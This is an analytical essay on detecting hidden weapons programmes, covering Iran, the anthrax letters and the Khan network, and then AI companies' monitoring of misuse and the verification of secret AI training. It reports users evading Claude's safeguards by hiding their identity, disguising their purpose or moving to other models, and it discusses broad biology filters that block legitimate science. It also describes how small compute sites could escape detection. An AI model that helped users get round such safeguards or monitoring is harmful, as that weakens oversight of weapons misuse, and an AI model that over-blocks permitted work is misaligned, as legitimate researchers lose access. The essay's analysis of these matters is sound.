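Allison and Herzog borrow three terms for how governments pursue a bomb. A government can hide its programme, "sprint" openly for a weapon, or "hedge" by building up civilian technology that would shorten a later sprint. A government whose hidden programme is discovered may pause, give up or sprint. Iran paused and then hedged by enriching uranium at declared plants, where inspectors could measure the work but not stop it.

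The formal process was slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. That month Iran announced that it would restart enrichment, and it stopped applying the additional protocol on wider inspections, which it had followed voluntarily. The Council passed six resolutions, and Iran ignored most of their demands. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks probably had more influence, since Iran gained the lifting of economic sanctions from the agreement it reached with six world powers in July 2015.

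Under that agreement, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium in gas form, enriched to 3.67 percent. It also accepted limits on its centrifuges and resumed applying the additional protocol. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that these limits were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would remain at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, an interval diplomats call the breakout time.

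Breakout time was a convenient measure for negotiators, but it applied only if Iran used its declared plants. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The agreement's main protection against a secret plant was the inspectors' wider access, which made it harder to supply and staff one unnoticed.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, hoping for stricter terms. Iran kept to the limits until July 2019, then began to exceed them. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* concludes that President Trump's "maximum pressure" and President Biden's mix of talks and new sanctions both failed, because Iran responded to each by advancing its programme.

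### Sabotage

Sabotage did real damage to Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran repaired it. Analysts outside government estimated that Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment site around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge production plant at Natanz, and in November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western agencies regarded as the head of Iran's former nuclear weapons programme.

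Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less access for inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the 2015 agreement came back into force. Iran later stopped the recording.

Attackers hit Natanz again on 11 April 2021. Five days later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level ever. The timing suggests retaliation, although Iran also had a reason to strengthen its position in talks that had opened in Vienna that month. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

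### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. The 12-day Israeli and American campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The attackers had no proof that Iran was building a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*, American intelligence agencies judged through 2025 that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in March 2026 that the agency had no evidence of a structured effort to make weapons.

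Supporters of the strikes can answer that proof would have come too late. Allison and Herzog note that a weapon's final assembly can happen in a small laboratory, where outsiders are unlikely to see it, so governments watch the production of nuclear material instead. With a breakout time of days, a government that waited for evidence of assembly might never have received any. But the same argument would justify attacking any hostile country with advanced enrichment, and the misjudgement of Iraq in 2003 shows how wrong a confident government can be about intentions.

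Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions on Iran only after the bombing. In August 2025 they used the "snapback" clause of the 2015 agreement, which can bring back old sanctions without a new vote and so without the risk of a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports that the United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, after leaving the agreement, and failed.

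The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, and the inspectors stopped nearly all their remaining work there. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities.

In June the two sides signed an interim deal. American officials said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could do so only after a final agreement (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). The deal collapsed within weeks. In August, Krauss saw no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun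 (*The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring*, 2026).

The most serious gap in the inspectors' knowledge concerns Iran's enriched uranium. Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for about 17 months. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran still refuses to send it abroad.

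Inspectors also do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted. Satellite images are of limited help because they cannot show what is inside a closed tunnel. The images in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* show repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz.

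*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). With inspectors shut out, the United States has offered a reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's programme, as police do for fugitives, and Iran has complained about this too.

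| Measure | Effect on the programme | Effect on inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| European talks, 2003–05 | Paused enrichment | Wider |
| UN action, 2006–10 | Enrichment grew | Narrower |
| 2015 agreement | Breakout time of at least a year | Widest |
| US withdrawal and sanctions, 2018 | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | Little change until 2021 |
| Sabotage, 2020–21 | Damage, then 60 percent enrichment | Narrower |
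| Strikes, 2025 and 2026 | Main plants destroyed or badly damaged | Almost none |

The strikes set back Iran's known capacity further than any earlier measure. US and Iranian officials both say that enrichment has not resumed, and neither the US government nor the agency has publicly described evidence of a secret plant. But the strikes also removed the inspectors, who were best placed to find one. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* says that the attacks may have ruined the chance of an effective agreement for years, and that Iran has threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving would end its duty under the treaty to admit inspectors.

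### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The investigators had every legal power that the agency's inspectors in Iran lacked, but still took nearly seven years to name a culprit.

The Justice Department's final summary of the case, published in 2010, describes a team of 25 to 30 full-time investigators who conducted more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. They also issued over 5,750 grand jury subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over evidence.

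For years, the FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a virologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Agents searched his home and followed him openly, and in August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called him a "person of interest". He lost his job. The government never charged him, and in 2008 it settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. Japanese police had made a similar mistake after the 1994 sarin attack in Matsumoto.

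The FBI eventually settled on Bruce Ivins as its suspect. He was an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute and had helped the FBI analyse material from the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The following week the Justice Department announced that he had acted alone.

Genetics provided the main scientific link. A few of the bacteria in the letters had distinctive mutations, and investigators looked for four of these mutations in more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from American and foreign laboratories. Only eight samples had all four, and all eight came originally from one flask in Ivins's care.

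In 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with it having come from the flask but did not prove this, partly because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The committee examined only the science, whereas the FBI also relied on Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory, his mental state and what it considered attempts to mislead investigators. No jury weighed the evidence, so nobody knows whether it would have proved his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

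Attribution was hard even within one country. The sender left no usable fingerprints or DNA. Many laboratories had shared the strain, and more than 100 people had access to the flask, so even a perfect genetic match would have identified the flask but not the sender. The FBI also needed advice from the same people who had the knowledge to commit the crime.

Scientists had to develop much of the forensic method during the investigation, which caused mistakes. Ivins submitted a sample from the flask in February 2002, but the FBI's repository rejected it because he had not prepared it as instructed. An outside laboratory kept a duplicate, which tested positive years later.

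The letters also carried slogans meant to sound like an Islamist militant's, and some early news reports linked the anthrax to Iraq. A government that retaliated based on those clues would have attacked a country for a crime the FBI later attributed to an American government employee. Cross uses the seven-year investigation to argue that any retaliation beyond protests and expulsions must meet a very high bar. He thinks this difficulty probably encourages some intelligence services to keep small covert programmes.

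### The Khan network and protected suspects

A. Q. Khan's network was part state and part private, so it fitted neither route. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality. The network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran received its first known offer in 1987.

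By about 2000 American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated Khan's network, but they kept watching to learn who its customers were. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities helped them stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. He spent five years under house arrest, until a court freed him.

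Prosecutors had limited success with Khan's suppliers. A German court sentenced one engineer to five and a half years in prison. In Switzerland, three members of the Tinner family admitted their part and served no further time in prison. One of them had worked for the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files before the case reached court. In this case, the prosecutors' need to show evidence to a judge conflicted with the intelligence agency's wish to protect its sources and keep watching.

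Within three months of Khan's confession, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires states to outlaw such trade. These laws are of little use if the suspect's own government doesn't want a trial. In 2014, the United States charged the Chinese businessman Li Fangwei over sales of missile parts to Iran and offered up to $5 million for his capture, but China did not hand him over.

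Sometimes investigators identify a suspect quickly but cannot arrest him. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London in November 2006 from poisoning with radioactive polonium. The poison left traces in hotels and aircraft, and within six months British prosecutors had enough evidence to charge Andrei Lugovoi with murder. Russia refused to extradite him, and he became a member of its parliament. Britain expelled four Russian diplomats, a mild penalty for a killing that a public inquiry later found the Russian state had probably approved.

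### Why retaliation suits states and policing suits individuals

The rule for a witness who suspects a colleague also applies to a government. If B is now the benefit of acting against a guilty party and L the harm of acting against an innocent one, the chance of being right must exceed

L / (B + L)

A mistaken search usually does an innocent person little harm. If the benefit of acting correctly (B) is 10 and the harm of acting mistakenly (L) is 2, the police need to be about 17 percent sure they are right before they search. A mistaken air strike could kill many people and start a war. If B is still 10 but L is 90, the government needs to be 90 percent sure before it strikes.

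This difference lets the police take a small step on weak evidence and use what they find to justify a larger one. Between states, the small step is an inspection, which the suspected state can refuse. Other governments may then have to choose between waiting and taking drastic action, with little new evidence to guide them.

A threat of retaliation works best against someone who expects to be identified and has something valuable that the retaliator can reach. A state has cities, ports and leaders who want to stay in power, and if inspectors find a secret enrichment plant, there is seldom doubt about which government is responsible. Iran's decision to halt its weapons work in 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, fits this reasoning. But a government under threat also has more reason to want nuclear weapons and to keep inspectors away from sites an enemy might attack.

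An unknown individual offers no such target. The United States could not have deterred Ivins, who worked in Maryland, by threatening military strikes, and someone who expects to stay anonymous can ignore threats. Armed groups with a base are more vulnerable to attack. Cross credits the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan with disrupting al-Qaeda's work on anthrax, which the group never rebuilt without a safe haven.

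Police powers, by contrast, work against small groups. Within its own territory, a government can search a suspect's home, tap a phone, compel witnesses to testify and close a laboratory, although someone then has to pay for the clean-up, as Reedley found. These powers don't work against a foreign government, because it controls the local police.

The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) concludes that the FBI and its partners have identified and stopped most domestic terrorist attacks involving chemicals. Most of those plots used ordinary industrial chemicals rather than nerve agents such as sarin, so this record is weaker evidence of how police would cope with a skilled group.

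## What has AI changed for small weapons projects, and what can AI companies see?

AI models could make a small weapons project more dangerous by giving its members skills they lack. They could also expose the project, because people who ask a model for help usually describe part of what they are doing, and the company that runs the model may be able to read those descriptions. Researchers have measured the first effect in controlled trials. The evidence for the second comes mostly from one American company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

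### Trials with novices

Uplift is the additional capability a person gains from a tool, here an AI model. By early 2025, models were beating specialists in written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But this result did not show whether a beginner with the same model could do the work in a laboratory.

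*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Everyone worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy.

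Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It did help with some steps. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells to the required standard, against 55 percent of the group without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

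With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its main result is compatible with anything from a quarter to 2.6 times as many completions with AI as without it. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, from 6 to 12 percent, the trial would have needed nearly 300 people in each group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range still included no benefit.

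The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. At least for the models of mid-2025, the result fits the view that much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge.

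AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer computing tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The samples were small, but the gap between the two results is large.

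Amazon tested whether a model it had not yet released would help people plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had only a search engine and some had the model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

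An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. The more sceptical of two expert panels put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver a weapon at 23 percent for radiological plans and 7 percent for biological ones. These percentages are expert guesses, because nobody carried out any of the plans. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

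A beginner who got much better at laboratory work would still face other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if AI made novices five times as successful in a future repeat of the laboratory trial.

All three studies tested people with little or no relevant training. AI may give more help to people who already have some training, and they are also the most likely to succeed with a biological weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Someone who can already handle cells may need only the right plan, and current models are best at planning.

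### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Models have improved faster than researchers can run laboratory trials, so the best public evidence on the newest ones comes from their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 distinguished the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources might use AI to get a known chemical or biological weapon from the risk that better-funded teams with expert support might use it to create a new one. Anthropic rated both risks as low or very low, and judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help well-resourced teams create new weapons.

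Anthropic became less confident within months. When it released Claude Mythos 5, it still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, similarly concluded that the model can help people with known weapons but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

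These assessments seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. This is partly because the newer models are about a year ahead of those in the trial. Anthropic also applies safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger, without waiting for proof that a novice has succeeded. Its ratings are therefore reasonable grounds for caution, but they do not measure how many more people could now make a weapon.

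### Missiles in Yemen and drones in Russia

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Mythos.

One group, in northern Yemen, was working on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

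The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since members were asking Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The company banned the accounts and found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. By then, the group had built simulation software that it could run offline without Claude.

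This was probably not an ordinary small actor. Anthropic does not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context makes clear that it is the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia. The Houthis control territory and already have missiles, much as Islamic State had land and captured equipment. AI reduced their need for programmers, but they still had to supply the rocket, the launch site and the engineering experience.

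The drone project in Russia was much closer to a small actor's work. Anthropic concluded that its developers were a small team of freelancers with ties to a regional university, not part of the state. They said they had funding from the defence ministry and other government bodies, a claim Anthropic could not verify. From mid-May 2026 they used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and strike without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

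Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team. Eight of them had done only ordinary freelance programming, so anyone checking any one of them would have seen nothing unusual.

The other weapons cases involved people in China and Russia who mostly seemed to work for defence manufacturers or research institutes. One was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find and contact foreign suppliers of dual-use goods. Anthropic found this activity especially hard to identify because requests for price quotes and supplier lists were "individually mundane". Each of Iraq's orders for growth media had looked just as ordinary on its own.

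### The biological cases

All five biological cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Across the weapons and biological cases, users hid who or where they were, disguised the purpose of their work, or took refused requests to other models.

| Research | What Claude contributed | Effect of the safeguards |
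|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data, study design and writing | Limited the researcher to weaker models |
| How pox viruses evade immune defences | A complete draft grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them | Help in building both | Mostly did not block it |
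| Redesigning toxins by computer | Research help and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The mosquito-borne virus case shows why a request's wording may not be enough to judge it. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter had already blocked the requests, but this combination led the company to investigate further. Still, a military institute may have an ordinary reason to study a disease that could affect its soldiers.

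In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports to a national research programme. Someone hiding a weapon might do that, but so might a scientist protecting an unpublished result. Even a frank account of the work might not reveal its purpose, because the researcher may not know it. Anthropic notes that most Biopreparat scientists did not know the purpose of their work.

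Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic already had reason to watch these users. In a search of all users, real cases would make up a much smaller share and false alarms would be a much bigger problem.

### A new kind of witness

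Governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons work like the Yemeni group's from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could instead follow the programme through its members' questions. Some were attempts to explain a failed test, and they showed what the engineers thought had gone wrong, which a satellite photograph of the launch could not have done.

An AI company can learn some things from conversations with its model that otherwise only a defector could explain, because the conversations contain plans, drafts and mistakes in the users' own words. But the company sees only the part of a project that users bring to its model, and it has no power to enter a building and check the rest.

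An AI company may also detect a project sooner than other outsiders. The Russian team started its drone work in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned its accounts by the end of August, at most three and a half months later. Foreign governments took 12 years to confirm Iraq's biological programme. But the comparison is biased in Anthropic's favour, because Anthropic can publish only the cases it found, and software work leaves records on its servers from the first day of use.

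Technical skill has become a poor clue to who is responsible, at least for cyberattacks, so investigators who see a sophisticated attack can be less sure that a state was behind it. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up attacks on many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, it concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how they coordinated AI systems and no longer for their technical skill.

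The same conclusion applies only partly to physical weapons. The Yemeni group had rockets, and the biological researchers had institutional backing and, in at least two cases, access to laboratories. AI can make a small team's software look like the work of a large one, but it cannot provide a launch site or a high-containment laboratory, so investigators can still learn a lot from what a group owns.

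In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the mosquito-borne virus research, but the operator of the service the researchers used regained access within days. A ban is also too small a penalty to deter a determined user. If someone values a finished project at 10 and the loss of an account at 1, the chance of being caught must exceed 10/11, or 91 percent, before the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. A user who is caught also keeps whatever the model has already written.

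Limiting what a user can get from a model seems to work better. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weaker ones, which Anthropic judged to be much less help than its better models would have been. Unlike deterrence, this kind of denial works even if the user is not afraid of being caught.

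### Who checks the company?

Almost everything the public knows about these cases comes from Anthropic. The company chose which cases to publish, judged how much Claude had helped and decided which details to withhold. An independent virologist cannot say whether a grant application looked suspicious without knowing the institution or the exact organism. Readers also cannot tell how many users the company investigated and cleared, or how many it wrongly banned.

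Anthropic has some incentive to exaggerate the evidence. The cases make the company look vigilant and support its argument for giving advanced biological capabilities only to approved users, a policy it already follows. The same publication also accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. But Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, because admitting that users got past its safeguards could damage its reputation.

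The company also decides what level of capability is dangerous enough to require stronger protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among its changes. It is sensible to revise a threshold as evidence improves, but outsiders will reasonably want to know whether a model would have crossed the previous threshold.

There is a good argument for withholding the names. If a company bans an innocent scientist by mistake, the scientist loses an account, so moderate evidence can justify a ban. Publicly linking that scientist to biological weapons could end their career or put them in danger, so it should require much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it shared information with governments and other companies where appropriate. Some outsiders can therefore act on the information, but the public still can't judge it. Independent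 specialists could read the full files in confidence and publish only how often they agreed with the company's conclusions.

### The cost to ordinary science

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-public version of its most capable model, an automated filter sent almost all biology questions instead to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic admits in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew legitimate users would find this frustrating. It preferred a broad filter to delaying the model by weeks or months.

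An update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors asking clinical questions. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

Such a rule could block research that leads to useful medicines. To develop captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on venom might stop a similar drug from being developed, but one that allowed this work would also allow the venom project among Anthropic's five cases. The harm from blocking too much is hard to measure because a drug that nobody develops, like an abandoned plot, leaves no record.

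### Access for vetted users

Anthropic checks the user as well as the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology. In August 2026 it was also working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. By November it had expanded the verification programme, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

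Filters often cannot identify the purpose of a request, but a company can check where an applicant works and whether the stated project exists. Vetting also makes attribution easier than it was in the anthrax letters case, where more than one person had access to the flask. If each conversation is linked to a verified person, investigators at least know whom to question.

Vetting users is weakest against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have been approved. A company that gives approved users more freedom therefore still needs to watch how they use it.

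Vetting also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic does not offer its service in some countries, so scientists there cannot use it legitimately, even for harmless research. Most of the projects in its 30-day search were ordinary civilian science. Independent researchers and new companies may also struggle to pass vetting because they have no university to vouch for them.

To detect misuse, AI companies need to keep records of users' requests as well as know who the users are. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data because a request that looks innocent on its own may be recognisable as misuse only when read with one from a month earlier. But a drug company may not want anyone to keep its unpublished ideas, and a store of scientists' private conversations would attract spies.

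### Models that nobody monitors

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numerical values that determine how the model behaves, so people can download the model and run it themselves. The developer then cannot read users' requests, close their accounts or recall the model. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safety training.

A consultant used Anthropic's model Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. In China, a military researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude while also running a separate model on an internal network. In both cases Anthropic saw the work only because the user had not yet moved all of it to a private model.

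The closer open models come to closed ones, the less such users lose by leaving a monitored service. In biology, some open models already do well on written tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model designed for programming roughly matched human experts on two tests of practical virology and work with dangerous pathogens, though it scored no better than other open models. This score alone is not alarming, because the laboratory trial showed that a model can do well on such tests without helping a beginner much. But it suggests that people can now get expert-level answers without going through a company that monitors its users.

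The comparison with Mythos 5 is more worrying because Anthropic thought that model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Once a downloadable model is equally capable, such groups could get that help without anyone monitoring their use.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one, may bring that moment closer. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude without permission since February 2026. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, but the safeguards did not carry over.

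Open models also have benefits. Biologists can use them when a commercial filter blocks their questions, and outside researchers can examine them in ways that a closed company might not allow. Developers who release open models therefore tend to ask how much a new model adds to what people can already download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection did this before releasing its model Beam by comparing how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Beam and with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

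A developer can compare a new model with the last one to learn whether the release increases the risk, but this comparison does not measure how much the whole series has added to what a person could do with a search engine. If each of ten releases made a novice 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, every step would look small, but the novice would end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

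## Could an AI project itself be kept secret?

A government or company could try to train a dangerous AI model in secret, rather than misuse one that another developer has already paid to train. No international agreement limits such training yet, but researchers have proposed several and have begun to study whether someone could violate one without being detected.

### What training needs

Training sets a model's internal values through an enormous number of small calculations, called operations. Thousands of specialised chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together in a data centre. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, each being the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 and its supporting equipment continuously draw roughly a kilowatt, and almost all of that power becomes heat that the building's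 cooling system must remove.

An outsider could therefore look for the building, its cooling equipment, its power supply, the chip purchases or the engineers. None of these reveals what the chips are calculating. A company that already owns a large data centre could train a banned model there without building anything new. Like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, it would have to hide only the site's purpose.

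### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing limits on AI training. A GPU is the type of chip used for most of this training. An agreement to limit training would usually set a threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Enforcing it involves keeping known chips under control, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

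Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would keep every known chip in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have access to the facility, and cameras and power meters would run continuously. The inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched, and they could cut the power if they still had doubts.

The records would have to be very complete. If a site with 10,000 H100s accounted for 95 percent of its chips' time over a month, the missing 5 percent would come to 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. The strictest of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so two such months would be enough to exceed that limit.

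New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and, as a last resort, halt production.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect both tasks to remain workable even if dangerous training needs much less computing in the future. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to search.

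### What is visible at each size

The last column of this table shows how many operations a site could perform in 290 days if each chip managed 400 trillion a second, about 40 percent of an H100's advertised maximum.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Operations in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | 10^27 |
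| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10^24 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of cooling towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

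Operators of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with only 100 would have nothing distinctive outside, even when viewed from a drone flying close by.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A large data centre's demand is high and barely changes between day and night, but the same is true of cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts resembles millions of ordinary business customers.

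Small sites are even harder to find because their base rate, the share of searched buildings that contain one, is low. Suppose ten secret sites exist among a million buildings, and a search method finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Investigators would have about 10,000 false leads, and only about one lead in a thousand would be real.

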